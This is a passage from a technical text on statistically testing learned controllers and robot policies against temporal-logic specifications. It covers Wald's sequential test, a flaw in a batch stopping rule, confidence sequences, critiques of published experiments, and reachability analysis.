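The tester can sometimes avoid the division by joining the specifications with "and" and testing the result as one formula. If 299 out of 299 runs satisfy the combined formula, its satisfaction probability exceeds 0.99 with 95% confidence. Each specification is at least as likely to be satisfied as the combined formula, so the same bound holds for all of them simultaneously, however many there are. But if some runs violate the combined formula, the tester can't tell from the count which specifications they violated. A tester who wants separate estimates has to use the individual verdicts and divide the allowance, and should plan for that from the start.

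## When sampling may stop

A fixed plan often requires more runs after the verdict is certain. The 628-run plan for the 0.99 threshold fails a controller at its third violation, which a controller with q = 0.9 reaches after 30 runs on average. The remaining runs can't change the verdict, so the tester may stop there without affecting either error rate. Stopping early saves few runs with a good controller, which needs 626 satisfying runs before a pass is certain.

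With a sequential method, the tester decides during sampling when to stop, and so can also approve a good controller early. Sequential methods need more care than a fixed plan because each opportunity to stop is another chance to stop on a misleading batch of samples.

### Wald's sequential probability ratio test

Abraham Wald published the standard sequential test in 1945. As in the fixed plan, the tester chooses p₁ below the threshold and p₀ above it, and accepts either answer for a controller in the indifference region between them. After N runs, of which K satisfy the specification, the test compares how well the two values explain the results. *A Probabilistic Temporal Logic with Frequency Operators and Its Model Checking* (2011) gives the ratio as

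Λ = p₀^K · (1 − p₀)^(N − K) / (p₁^K · (1 − p₁)^(N − K))

The logarithm of Λ is easier to track. Each satisfying run adds ln(p₀/p₁) to it, and each violation adds a negative amount, ln((1 − p₀)/(1 − p₁)). Let α be the accepted risk of approving a controller with q ≤ p₁, and β the accepted risk of rejecting one with q ≥ p₀. The test approves the controller when ln Λ reaches ln((1 − β)/α) and rejects it when ln Λ falls to ln(β/(1 − α)). *Statistical Verification of Quantitative Hyperproperties* (2026) uses the same boundaries.

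Suppose the threshold is 0.85, with p₀ = 0.9, p₁ = 0.8 and both risks at 0.05:

- a satisfying run adds ln(0.9/0.8) = 0.1178
- a violation adds ln(0.1/0.2) = −0.6931
- the boundaries are ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.9444 and −2.9444

The total reaches 2.9446 after 25 straight satisfying runs, just enough for approval, and falls to −3.47 after five straight violations, which leads to rejection. One violation cancels almost six satisfying runs, so a controller with a single early violation needs 32 runs for approval instead of 25.

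Most tests take longer, since even a controller with q = 0.9 has only a 7% chance of 25 straight satisfying runs. Wald's approximation gives an average of about 72 runs when q = 0.9 and about 60 when q = 0.8. A test with a fixed number of runs and the same error limits needs about 135. According to *SReach* (2014), which describes a verification tool that includes the sequential test, no other sequential test has a smaller average sample size, though strictly this holds only when q equals p₀ or p₁.

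Wald's boundaries are approximate, so in this example either error rate could be as high as 1/19, or 5.3%, although their sum can't exceed 10%. A tester who wants each rate held strictly to 5% can move the boundaries to ln 20 and −ln 20, which raises the number of runs from 25 to 26.

The savings are also large at high thresholds. With p₁ = 0.99 and p₀ = 0.999, the values used for the 628-run plan, the test ends in approval after 326 runs if all of them satisfy the specification. A controller with q = 0.999 has a 72% chance of approval at that point and a 90% chance within 581 runs. However, approval takes 837 runs if two of them are violations, and the test has no maximum length.

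### What the indifference region costs

The error limits do not apply to a controller with q between p₁ and p₀. If q is 0.86 and the threshold is 0.85, the test above may well reject, and the tester has agreed in advance not to count this as an error. Budde and colleagues consider Wald's test sound provided the tester accepts this condition.

A narrower indifference region makes the answer more informative but takes more runs. With p₁ = 0.84 and p₀ = 0.86 instead of 0.8 and 0.9, the average number of runs for a controller that satisfies the specification with probability p₀ rises from about 72 to about 1,700.

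Many authors assume that q differs from the threshold by more than some known margin, which places it outside the region. *Statistical Model Checking for Hyperproperties* (2019) explains that testing the two edges of the region is then enough. But the tester usually cannot check this assumption, because q is unknown.

### Adding batches until the result is significant

In *Statistical Verification of Hyperproperties for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Wang, Zarei and colleagues (2019) call the choice of margin somewhat arbitrary and propose a rule that doesn't need one. Their paper concerns requirements that compare several runs, but the rule works equally well for requirements on single runs. Zarei and colleagues use it to verify neural-network controllers.

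The tester picks a target significance level and a batch size, then repeats these steps:

1. Carry out one more batch of runs and update K and N.
2. Take "q is above p" as the provisional answer if K/N is above the threshold p, and "q is below p" if it is below.
3. Compute the Clopper–Pearson significance level of that answer from all the runs so far.
4. Stop and report the answer if the level has reached the target. Otherwise go back to step 1.

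If the pass rate is below p, the level in step 3 is the probability that a controller with q exactly equal to p would have K or fewer satisfying runs out of N. If the pass rate is above p, the level is the probability that such a controller would have K or more.

Both papers state that, as long as q differs from p by any amount, the rule stops with probability 1 and gives the correct answer with probability at least one minus the target error probability. If this were right, the rule would clearly be preferable to Wald's test, because it would allow early stopping without an indifference region.

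### An exact check of the error

To test the claim on a small case, let the threshold be 0.5 and the target 0.05, and let the tester check after every run. Suppose q is just above 0.5, so "above" is the correct answer. Each sequence of N verdicts then has a probability of almost exactly 1/2^N.

Four straight violations have a significance level of 1/16, or 0.0625, so sampling continues. A fifth lowers the level to 1/32, and the rule stops sampling with the wrong answer.

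The rule can next stop wrongly at run 8, with one satisfying run, where the level is 9/256, or 0.035. The satisfying run must be among the first five, since otherwise the rule would have stopped at run 5. Five sequences meet this condition, with a total probability of 5/256.

The probability of a wrong answer by run 8 is therefore 8/256 + 5/256 = 13/256, or 0.0508. This is already above the target, and the total keeps growing:

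| Wrong stop at run | Satisfying runs | Level at that point | Probability of stopping there | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0.031 | 0.0313 | 0.0313 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.035 | 0.0195 | 0.0508 |
| 11 | 2 | 0.033 | 0.0122 | 0.0630 |
| 13 | 3 | 0.046 | 0.0159 | 0.0789 |
| 16 | 4 | 0.038 | 0.0087 | 0.0876 |
| 18 | 5 | 0.048 | 0.0111 | 0.0987 |

Every level in the third column is below 0.05, so each stop looks valid on its own. The excess comes from adding them up.

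A symmetry argument gives the eventual total. Suppose first that q is exactly 0.5. The law of the iterated logarithm, a theorem about how far averages stray from their mean, implies that the pass rate will eventually be far enough from 0.5 to stop the rule, with probability 1. Since satisfying and violating runs are equally likely, the rule answers "above" and "below" equally often.

For any fixed number of runs, the probability of stopping within those runs with a wrong answer changes continuously with q, so a small enough increase in q above 0.5 hardly affects it. The probability of a wrong answer therefore approaches one half as q approaches the threshold. This holds for any target above zero and any batch size, so a stricter target or larger batches can't restore the guarantee.

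The same problem arises when the threshold is 0.9 instead of 0.5, with the same target and a check after every run. If a controller's q is just below 0.9, the rule wrongly approves it after 29 runs without a violation, which has a probability of 4.7%. The rule also approves it after 46 runs with one violation, which raises the total probability of wrongful approval to 7.2%, and after 61 runs with two, which raises it to 9.0%.

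The error is much less likely when q is far from the threshold. If q is 0.9 and the threshold is 0.5, the probability of five straight violations is 1 in 100,000. Benchmarks with such values of q are therefore unlikely to reveal the error.

### The gap in the proof

Wang and colleagues prove correctness by splitting the outcomes according to the step at which the rule stops. For each step, they assert that the answer is correct with probability above one minus the target error probability, given that the rule stopped there. Averaging over the steps would give the theorem.

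But a Clopper–Pearson level limits the error only for a number of runs fixed in advance, not among the batches that trigger a stop. In the example, the rule can stop at run 5 only after five satisfying runs or five violations. When q is just above 0.5, these are almost equally likely, so an answer at run 5 is correct about half the time rather than 95% of the time.

The example satisfies all of the paper's assumptions, so the claim that the error stays below the target is false as stated. The runs are independent, and q differs from p, which is the theorem's only condition on q. The proof uses that condition only to show that the rule eventually stops. The rule was meant to avoid assuming a known margin between q and p, but even that assumption wouldn't be enough by itself, because the error is still close to one half when the margin is small.

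Chen and Chen (2013), in *Exact Methods for Multistage Estimation of a Binomial Proportion*, point out the same mistake in an earlier method by Franzén, who kept sampling until a fixed-sample interval was narrow enough and then claimed that interval's full confidence. Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, list six papers that learn an unknown system's transition probabilities from samples and whose correctness proofs reuse the whole confidence level at every check. They couldn't find a case where the implementations based on Okamoto's bound reliably fail, which they attribute to the bound being so conservative.

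### Stopping when the interval is narrow enough

Statistical model checkers often decide when to stop based on precision rather than a threshold. The user specifies a half-width, and the tool recomputes the confidence interval after every run until it is narrow enough. Budde and colleagues show that this stopping rule is also unsound, even with Clopper–Pearson intervals.

This happens because the width of the interval depends on the pass rate. At a confidence level of 90% and a target half-width of 0.05, the Clopper–Pearson interval is narrow enough after 29 runs without a violation, when it extends from 0.902 to 1. A controller with q = 0.9 has a 4.7% chance of passing all 29 runs, and the tool then reports an interval that excludes the true value. If sampling had continued, violations would probably have corrected the estimate. The rule therefore tends to stop sampling when the observed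 pass rate is extreme.

Of the ten tools in their survey that support this kind of stopping, two use a sound method by default:

| Default method for a requested half-width | Proved sound | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| Okamoto, with the number of runs computed beforehand | yes | Plasma Lab, SBIP |
| Clopper–Pearson, checked after every run | no | UPPAAL SMC |
| Wald, checked after every run | no | COSMOS, MultiVeSta |
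| Student's t, checked after every run | no | FIG, HYPEG, PRISM |
| Chen's method | no | SMC Storm, MODES (earlier version) |

Chen's method had sufficient coverage in their calculations, but no one has proved that it always does. In their experiments on averages, the Wald version's coverage was significantly below the nominal 95% in 16 of 44 cases and as low as 72.3% in one. With a fixed number of runs, the Wald interval's lowest coverage was 90.8%.

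### Fixed numbers, two steps and Frey's correction

The simplest remedy is to compute the number of runs beforehand from the worst case and not stop early. For a half-width of 0.05 at 90% confidence, Budde and colleagues calculate that Clopper–Pearson needs 290 runs, whereas Okamoto's bound needs 600. They recommend this method and built it into MODES. Its drawbacks are that sampling can continue after the answer is clear and that the result may be inconclusive for a threshold question.

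A two-step method avoids some of those runs. The tester uses part of the error allowance to get a rough interval for q from a pilot sample, then sets the number of further runs for the worst case within that interval. For example, a half-width of 0.01 at 95% confidence takes 9,701 runs if nothing is known about q. If a pilot that uses half the allowance shows that q is at least 0.95, about 2,500 further runs are enough. The method is sound, but the tester can adjust the number of runs only once, and a pilot that is too small rules out few values of q.

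In 2010, Frey proposed a correction that still checks after every run but uses a stricter confidence level each time. A computer search finds the level that gives the intended overall coverage. Chen and Chen describe a similar method, which they trace to work by one of them that predates Frey's paper. They verify coverage over whole ranges of q, because coverage jumps as q varies and testing only selected values could miss a shortfall.

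This correction wastes very few runs but needs heavy computation. Budde and colleagues report that finding Frey's level becomes very hard at around 100 to 1,000 runs, while a test of a 0.99 threshold needs at least 299. The correction also requires a maximum number of runs, which exists when the tester asks for a given width. The batch rule has no maximum, and by the symmetry argument no constant level could correct it. To use the correction with the batch rule, a tester has to set a maximum and accept that some tests will end undecided.

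### Sharing the error allowance over several checks

A tester can also divide the allowed error probability among the checks, as the Bonferroni correction divides it among specifications. The error probabilities of the checks then add up to no more than the total allowed, whichever check ends the test.

Suppose a tester wants to declare that q exceeds 0.99 with an overall risk of 5%, and plans two checks at 2.5% each. After 368 runs, the tester approves the controller if there are no violations. Otherwise, the tester continues to 720 runs and approves if there are at most two violations in total. A controller with q = 0.999 passes the first check 69% of the time, so it needs about 476 runs on average, and it fails the test about 3% of the time. The 628-run plan fails this controller slightly less often but needs at least 626 runs to approve it.

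The tester doesn't have to limit the number of checks in advance, provided that the allowances have a finite sum. Kueffner and colleagues analyse two schedules. One halves the allowance at each check, and the other gives check i the share 6/(π²i²), with the shares adding up to 1. If the checks are equally spaced, halving reduces the allowance so quickly that the interval widths don't approach zero, however many runs the tester adds. The widths do approach zero under the second schedule.

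The squared schedule would also fix the batch rule. At check i, the tester compares the Clopper–Pearson level with 6α/(π²i²) instead of α. With α = 0.05, the limit is 0.030 at the first check, 0.0076 at the second and 0.0003 at the tenth. The error then stays below 5% for every q, and the test still ends with probability 1 unless q equals the threshold. The test needs no indifference region, but it requires more runs.

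*Hypothesis testing for Markov chain Monte Carlo* (2014) had already given a sound threshold test for dependent samples without an indifference region. The tester checks the stopping condition only at sample sizes that grow by a constant factor. Widely spaced checks use up less of the allowed error probability, but the tester may have to wait a long time for the next check.

### Confidence sequences

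Dividing the allowance is wasteful when checks are frequent, because it treats each check as a separate experiment. The results at runs 500 and 501 are almost the same, so their risks of error largely overlap. A confidence sequence uses this overlap to give an interval after every run, and with probability at least 1 − α all of these intervals contain q. An ordinary confidence interval has that guarantee only for each number of runs separately. Kueffner and colleagues prove that validity at all times is equivalent to validity at any stopping time that depends only on the results so far. The tester can therefore stop for any reason, such as a clear answer or an exhausted budget.

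In one construction, an imaginary gambler for each candidate value of q starts with one unit of money and bets on every run at odds that would be fair if the candidate were correct. Before each run, the gambler uses only earlier runs to predict the probability that the specification will be satisfied. A satisfying run multiplies the money by the ratio of the predicted probability to the candidate, and a violation multiplies it by the ratio of one minus the predicted probability to one minus the candidate.

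If the candidate is the true value, the gambler's expected wealth stays at one unit. By Ville's inequality, a theorem about fair games, the probability that the gambler's wealth ever reaches 1/α units is then at most α. At α = 0.05, the tester rules out each candidate against which the gambler's wealth has reached 20 units, and the remaining candidates form the interval.

Suppose the gambler starts with a uniform prior. After s satisfying runs and no violations, the predicted probability that the next run satisfies the specification is (s + 1)/(s + 2). After N satisfying runs, the wealth against a candidate q is 1/((N + 1) · q^N). For q = 0.99, it reaches 20 at run 984. Under a beta prior with parameters 100 and 1, which favors high satisfaction probabilities, it reaches 20 at run 472.

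In the Bayesian calculation, the same optimistic prior cut the requirement to 199 runs, but the conclusion was only as trustworthy as the prior. With a confidence sequence, a poor prior increases the number of runs needed, but the 5% limit still holds.

In Wald's closely related test, the gambler makes the same prediction, p₀, before every run and bets against the single candidate p₁. With a prediction of 0.999 against 0.99, the wealth reaches 20 after 332 satisfying runs. The chance of a wrong approval stays below 5% without any assumption about the indifference region. But the gambler loses on average against a controller with q below about 0.996. The test will therefore often fail to approve a controller with q = 0.995 however long it runs, whereas a gambler who learns from the results would eventually approve it.

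The following table compares the methods for a threshold of 0.99 and a 5% risk of wrong approval. It gives the number of runs needed for approval when there are no violations:

| Method | Runs | When the tester may check |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed test | 299 | once |
| Wald-type test with a prediction of 0.999 | 332 | after every run |
| Two checks sharing the allowance | 368 | at 368 and 720 runs |
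| Confidence sequence, optimistic prior | 472 | after every run |
| Confidence sequence, uniform prior | 984 | after every run |
| Clopper–Pearson with the squared schedule | about 1,840 | after every run |

A Wald-type test or a few planned checks are therefore more efficient than a general-purpose confidence sequence for approving a single controller at a high threshold. The confidence sequence is worth using when the tester can't predict either how good the controller will be or when sampling will have to end.

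Kueffner and colleagues tested confidence sequences on models with many unknown transition probabilities, and their methods needed on average a fiftieth of the samples of an earlier sound method. Part of that gain came from better choices of which parts of the model to sample, and they counted each timeout as twice the worst method's result, so the factor doesn't apply to repeated runs of one controller. The computation is fast, since even their unoptimised program handled thousands of updates per second.

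## Experiments on neural-network controllers

In an early demonstration, Zarei and colleagues applied statistical verification to learned controllers in three simulated systems. They used the batch rule to decide when to stop sampling, so their stated error levels are not guaranteed. Their run counts are still a good guide to how much sampling is needed, and most of their answers are clear enough to use.

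### A car, a walking robot and a magnet

| System | Network layers | Specification | What varied between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | 25 and 15 neurons | F[0, δ] (x > 0.6), with δ = 4, 7 or 10 s | starting position and velocity |
| Walking robot | 400 and 400 neurons | F[0, 5 s] (x > δ) ∧ G[0, 5 s] (upright and on course), with δ = 2.4 or 3.0 | starting position and velocity of the feet |
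| Magnetic levitation | seven layers of 5 neurons | G[0, 5 s] (accumulated error < δ), with δ = 1.00, 1.05 or 1.10 | the target height |

The robot's network takes 29 measurements as input and sets the torques at the ankle, knee and hip of each leg. "Upright and on course" means the robot drifts sideways by no more than 0.5, keeps its height at 0.1 or above, and never rolls, pitches or yaws by more than 45 degrees.

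The third controller holds a magnet at a target height above an electromagnet. Its specification requires the absolute error in height, added up over time, to stay below δ for the whole 5 seconds. This total never decreases, so Zarei and colleagues checked only its final value.

For each combination of δ, threshold p and significance level (0.01 or 0.05), they repeated the procedure 100 times. They treated the majority answer, "above p" or "below p", as correct and reported accuracy as the share of repetitions that agreed with it. This measure would miss a setting in which the procedure is usually wrong. A large separate sample for each setting would have been a better reference.

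### Reading the answers

The published answers, "True" and "False", refer to the claim the algorithm tests, which is that the satisfaction probability is below p. The run counts confirm that "True" means below p. For the car, with a time limit of 4 s and p = 0.9, the algorithm returned "True" after an average of 3.5 runs at the 0.01 level and 2.2 runs at the 0.05 level. Two violations in a row are enough to show that the probability is below 0.9, whereas showing that it is above 0.9 takes at least 44 runs at the 0.01 level and at least 29 at the 0.05 level.

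These are the car's results at the 0.01 level, with the average number of runs in brackets:

| Time limit | p = 0.3 | p = 0.6 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 s | below (34) | below (8.9) | below (3.5) |
| 7 s | above (120) | below (35) | below (5.4) |
| 10 s | above (6.6) | above (24) | below (160) |

The probability that the car reaches the top within 4 s is therefore below 0.3. It is between 0.3 and 0.6 for 7 s, and between 0.6 and 0.9 for 10 s. The paper's text contradicts its table by stating that the car meets the 0.9 threshold at 10 s.

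For the magnet, the probability of keeping the error below δ is less than 0.5 at δ = 1.00 and 1.05, and between 0.5 and 0.7 at δ = 1.10, so the median error is between 1.05 and 1.10. The paper's text can't be right that the error stays below 1.05 with probability 0.5 but not below 1.10, because any error below 1.05 is also below 1.10.

The robot's results are harder to interpret because the table lists 0.02, 0.12 and 0.20 as thresholds, while the text describes them as tolerated failure rates. If they are thresholds, one row reports a probability below 0.20 at the 0.01 level after an average of 13 runs, but this conclusion requires at least 21. If they are failure rates, another row reports a probability above 0.98 after 74 runs, but this requires at least 228. Neither reading is consistent with the run counts, so the table is useful only for showing the scale of the computation, which took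 6.5 to 160 runs on average and at most 0.55 seconds per repetition on a desktop computer.

Each repetition of the car experiment took at most 0.2 seconds. The slowest magnet setting took 55 seconds for 330 runs, even though the magnet's controller has the smallest of the three networks. Simulating the magnet evidently took far longer than evaluating its network.

The run counts are low partly because the tests were easy to decide. In every car and magnet setting with p = 0.9, the controller fell short of that threshold, often by a wide margin, and a few violations were enough to show it. The highest threshold that these two controllers exceeded in any setting was 0.6. Approving a controller at a threshold of 0.99 would have required at least 459 runs at the 0.01 significance level.

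### Wrong answers near the threshold

At the 0.05 level, 19 of 2,400 repetitions disagreed with the majority, and at the 0.01 level, 3 of 2,400 did. These low totals mostly reflect settings where the satisfaction probability was far from the threshold p. Of the 19 disagreements, 15 came from the five settings where the probability was closest to p, which needed more than 50 runs on average.

Eight of the 15 wrong answers came from one setting, the magnet with δ = 1.10 and p = 0.5. If the error rate there were exactly 5%, eight or more wrong answers in 100 would occur about one time in eight. With five difficult settings at that rate, the chance that at least one would produce eight or more is about even, so the count is weak evidence of a fault.

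The batch rule's known weakness near the threshold is a better reason to suspect an error rate above 5%. The averages near two runs show that the batches contained at most two runs, so the procedure checked its result very often. If the magnet's true probability is 0.55 and the rule checks after every run, it has given a wrong answer in 5.0% of repetitions by run 18, and the percentage keeps rising. Distinguishing an error rate of 8% from one of 5% would take about 400 repetitions.

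### Accepting or rejecting a vendor's controller

Later work has tested learned controllers with far more runs. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) considers a client who receives a trained controller from a vendor and can query it but not inspect it. In reinforcement learning, where a controller learns by trial and error from a reward, the controller is usually called a policy.

GS and colleagues used three simulated tasks from the Safety Gymnasium benchmark, with an ant-like robot, a car and a simple point robot. The simulator adds to a running cost whenever the policy breaks a safety rule. A run passes if the robot achieves its goal and the total cost is at most 100. They don't write this criterion in STL, but one could add the running cost to the signal, as with the magnet's accumulated error, and require that it always stay at or below 100.

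GS and colleagues trained one policy for each task with each of four algorithms. PPO and TRPO maximise only the reward, while their "Lagrangian" versions add a penalty for the safety cost. After training, they froze each policy, carried out 10,000 new runs and computed a Clopper–Pearson upper limit on the failure probability. A policy passes if this limit is at most 5%. Because the number of runs is fixed, the limit's confidence guarantee holds in full. A Bonferroni correction across nine combinations of sensor and action noise, including no noise, keeps the overall confidence level at 90%.

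The failure rates without noise were:

| Task | PPO | PPO-Lagrangian | TRPO | TRPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 99.1% | 80.9% | 99.9% | 0.8% |
| Car | 19.5% | 13.7% | 19.7% | 4.6% |
| Point robot | 10.6% | 7.8% | 12.3% | 2.9% |

Only two of the 12 policies passed, both trained with TRPO-Lagrangian. The upper bound was 1.04% for the ant and 3.28% for the point robot. Several of the other policies would have been acceptable if judged only on reaching the goal. The ant trained with TRPO missed its goal in 1.5% of runs but exceeded the cost limit in 99.8%. The car trained with PPO never missed its goal but exceeded the cost limit in 19.5% of runs.

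The car trained with TRPO-Lagrangian narrowly failed, with 460 failures in 10,000 runs and an upper limit of 5.10%. With a small amount of random noise added to its actions, it passed, with 444 failures and a limit of 4.93%. The gap of 16 failures could easily be chance, because the difference between two such counts has a standard deviation of about 30, so it doesn't show that noise improves the policy. At a failure rate of 4.6%, the corrected limit would drop below 5% after about 16,000 runs. A client who had planned from the start to test only the noise-free setting would not have needed the correction, and would have accepted the policy because the same 460 failures give an uncorrected 90% limit of about 4.9%.

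The number of runs needed for a certificate depends heavily on how many failures occur. GS and colleagues calculate that, for a single test at 90% confidence, 45 runs without a failure are enough to certify a failure probability of at most 5%. With 10 failures the minimum is 306 runs, and with 50 it is 1,202.

The verdicts also depend on the cost limit. The Lagrangian algorithms used a target average cost of 25 during training, while the client's limit for a single run was 100. For the ant, GS and colleagues repeated the calculation for the same policy behaviour with other cost limits, under nine combinations of small bounded disturbances. The average upper bound on the failure probability was 3% with a cost limit of 100, 38% with 50 and 80% with 25.

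Sensor noise had an even larger effect. Adding random noise scaled to 5% of each measurement's range raised the ant's failure rate from 0.8% to 92%, a risk that a client could not detect from a certificate based on noise-free runs.

GS and colleagues also used Hoeffding's inequality to put a lower limit on the average reward. For the point robot trained with TRPO-Lagrangian, the average reward was 21.7 and the lower limit was −278. A gap of 300 after 10,000 runs corresponds to an assumed reward range of about 20,000, which is so wide that the limit is useless in practice. The limits on the failure probability are much tighter because a pass-or-fail result can only be 0 or 1.

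Each certificate applies to one trained network. GS and colleagues used a single random seed per algorithm, so retraining with TRPO-Lagrangian could produce a policy that fails. To compare the algorithms themselves, they would have to train each one several times.

### Twenty runs of an F-16 controller

In *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control*, Beirami and Islam (2026) tested a learned throttle controller for a simulated F-16 fighter against an STL specification. The simulation tracks only airspeed and engine power and holds the other flight variables fixed. Under normal conditions, the specification requires the airspeed to stay within 5% of its target for the last 10 seconds of a 60-second run.

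The experiment compared the PPO policy alone with two protected versions. One limits how quickly the throttle can change. The other has a shield, which predicts the airspeed a few steps ahead, allows for prediction error and chooses a throttle setting that keeps the worst predicted outcome within the specification if possible. Each of the three versions passed all 20 runs under normal conditions.

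In the hardest scenario, Beirami and Islam changed the aerodynamic model, capped the throttle, added noise and delay, and made the target speed jump during the run. They also tightened the specification to within 2% for the last 5 seconds. They report pass rates without confidence intervals. Clopper–Pearson intervals for their counts are wide:

| Version | Satisfying runs | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
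| PPO alone | 12 of 20 | 36% to 81% |
| PPO with throttle limit | 15 of 20 | 51% to 91% |
| PPO with shield | 19 of 20 | 75% to 99.9% |

Fisher's exact test, which compares two pass rates, gives a two-sided p-value of 0.02 for the shield against PPO alone, so the shield's advantage is unlikely to be luck if the runs are independent. Against the throttle limit, the p-value is 0.18, so 20 runs can't establish that the shield protects better. Beirami and Islam describe the result as a strong probabilistic safety guarantee, but the shield's runs support a satisfaction probability of only about 75%. Even 20 passes out of 20 would support only 83%.

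The experiment also doesn't show why PPO alone dropped from 100% to 60%, because the disturbances increased and the specification became stricter at the same time. Checking the recorded runs from the hardest scenario against the original 5% specification would have separated the two effects without new simulation.

### Robots that follow written instructions

Vision-language-action models are large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Most benchmarks score them by whether the robot finishes the task. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) added STL safety requirements to two existing benchmarks without changing the tasks. The two are LIBERO, where a robot arm works at a table, and RoboCasa-365, where a mobile robot works in kitchens.

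The requirements come in eight families. For example, contact forces must not exceed 200 newtons, the robot must not move a neighbouring object by more than 5 mm, and it must not tilt an object by more than 15 degrees while carrying it. Fan and colleagues took the limits from safety standards, hardware data and similar references, so that the tested models could not influence them. They apply each requirement only where it makes sense, so they drop the tilt limit when the robot has to tilt a bottle to slide it into a wine rack. A run is safe if it satisfies all the requirements that apply.

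One study tested 18 models on LIBERO for 800 runs each, and nine on RoboCasa-365 for 900 runs each. Fifteen of the LIBERO models finished more than 90% of their tasks, yet 18% to 28% of their runs were unsafe. On RoboCasa-365, 38% to 56% of the successful runs violated at least one requirement.

The safest model on LIBERO was unsafe in 18% of 800 runs, with a 95% interval of about 15% to 21%. Fan and colleagues use Wilson intervals, which differ little from Clopper–Pearson intervals at such rates. The definition of unsafe is a larger source of uncertainty, since nudging a neighbouring object by 6 mm already counts as a violation. The rates are also averages over a fixed set of tasks, 40 in LIBERO and 18 in RoboCasa-365, so the intervals don't apply to other tasks.

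Some models can look safe because they do little. On LIBERO, GR00T-N1.7 had a task completion rate 24.8 percentage points higher than the older OpenVLA-7B, but it satisfied the safety requirements in 72.0% of runs, compared with 77.4% for OpenVLA-7B. A robot that never picks up a cup satisfies a limit on tilting it vacuously, as described earlier. This makes safety rates per run hard to compare between strong and weak models.

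*SafeManip* (2026) avoids this by counting violations relative to the number of times a requirement becomes relevant. It uses a temporal logic for finite sequences of events instead of STL. Even by this measure, the most capable of the seven policies it covers were often the least safe, so fewer opportunities for violations can't fully explain weaker models' better records. *MANIGUARD* (2026) similarly reports a separate violation rate for runs in which the robot engages with the task, and also records when the first violation occurs. Weak policies tended to violate a requirement at first contact with an object. Two stronger policies got further in stacking tasks, with a median first violation about a quarter of the way through the run.

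Safety verdicts can also be used for training. Fan and colleagues trained one model further on their benchmark's verdicts, which raised its share of safe runs on one group of LIBERO tasks from 85.0% to 90.8%, averaged over three training runs. *Logic-VLA* (2026) likewise adds STL requirements after a model's main training. Other tools, including *ROVER* (2025) and *SPECOLA* (2026), score each run by its robustness instead of only passing or failing it.

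### From simulators to real robots

Almost all of these results come from simulators, where a monitor can read the exact position of every object. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue et al., 2026), a survey of about 150 methods for judging robot behaviour, points out that the same checks on a real robot need cameras and software to estimate those positions. It also finds that papers report the check's error rate far less often than the policy's success rate.

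Fan and colleagues ran a small pilot on a real robot arm, took verdicts from labelled videos, and again found runs that were successful but unsafe. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) defines the statistical goal for such tests as a confidence interval for a policy's average performance over a stated distribution of real environments.

Errors in the monitor would bias any such interval. If a robot violates its specification in 2% of runs and a camera-based monitor misses half of the violations without raising false alarms, the recorded violation rate will settle near 1%. More runs will only narrow the interval around the wrong value.

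## Why sampling costs less than proof, and what it gives up

Formal verification has to cover every run from a stated set of starting states, including runs nobody has simulated. For learned controllers, the usual method is reachability analysis. For each time step, a program computes a set that contains every state the system could be in, and it checks the specification on these sets instead of on individual runs.

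### How a proof covers every run

Take the mountain car with the specification F[0, 4 s] (x > 0.6) ∧ G[0, 4 s] (speed < 1). The analysis starts from a box of positions and velocities and repeats two operations until it reaches 4 s:

1. Find bounds on the commands that the network can give for any state in the current set.
2. Apply the plant's equations to the whole set, allowing every command within the bounds and every permitted disturbance, and enclose the result in a new set.

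The network's activation functions, the nonlinear functions between its layers of weighted sums, make the first operation difficult. The most common one, ReLU, returns its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. If a neuron's input z is positive for every state in the set, or negative for every state, ReLU is linear over the set and the bound is exact. If z ranges from −1 to 1, a tool can enclose the output between 0 and the line (z + 1)/2. At z = 0, the upper bound is then 0.5, although the true output is 0.

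The computed sets therefore contain all the reachable states and usually some unreachable ones. This is safe because if every state in a computed set meets a condition, so does every reachable state in it.

The "always" half of the formula holds if every set lies entirely below a speed of 1, and the "eventually" half holds if at least one set lies entirely above x = 0.6. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, prove that checks of this kind are sufficient for safety, but they are not necessary. For example, if fast cars leave a goal region before slow ones enter it, every run visits the goal even though no set lies entirely inside it. A failed check therefore does not show that any run violates the specification.

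### Why the computed sets grow

The bounds can become very loose even for a simple system. Let the plant be x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t), and let the network output u = −0.5x, so that each step halves x. If x starts between −1 and 1, every run is within 0.001 of zero after ten steps. Tracking only the ranges of x and u puts u between −0.5 and 0.5, and therefore x + u between −1.5 and 1.5, because the ranges don't record that u always offsets half of x. The computed range grows by half at every step, and after ten steps it extends from about −58 to 58.

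Tools limit this growth by expressing later states as functions of the starting state, which preserves such relations but takes more computation. Sets represented as boxes also lose precision when a vehicle turns, because an upright box drawn around a tilted one is larger. Akinwande and colleagues believe this is why their tool, CLIPPER, needed 79 seconds for a turning vehicle that CORA, which uses more flexible shapes, handled in 13.

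Another remedy is to split the starting set and analyse each piece separately. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, by Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), describes the latest round of an annual friendly competition for tools that verify neural-network control. One tool, CROWN-Reach, verified a simulated quadrotor by cutting its starting set into 1,024 pieces. That set varies in six quantities, so halving every piece along all six would give 65,536 pieces. In general, dividing each of n dimensions into k parts gives k^n pieces.

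A tool can also split on a neuron, treating positive and negative inputs as separate cases. Each case is exact, but k undecided neurons can produce 2^k cases. The network runs at every control step, so ten undecided neurons at each of 50 steps could produce up to 2^500 cases. Practical tools avoid almost all of these by splitting only where the bounds are too loose.

No known method avoids such growth on every problem. *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (2024) recounts a proof by Katz and colleagues that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network can map some input in one region to an output in another. All known algorithms for NP-complete problems take more than polynomial time in the worst case. Their proof covers a single pass through the network, while a control loop repeats the pass at every step.

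Without a time limit, similar questions become undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer all of them. STL's bounded windows avoid this difficulty, but systems with continuous states and random disturbances pose another. *Certificates Synthesis for A Class of Observational Properties in Stochastic Systems* (2026) describes verification of these systems as undecidable in general and looks for sufficient conditions that are easier to check.

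### What a proof needs to know

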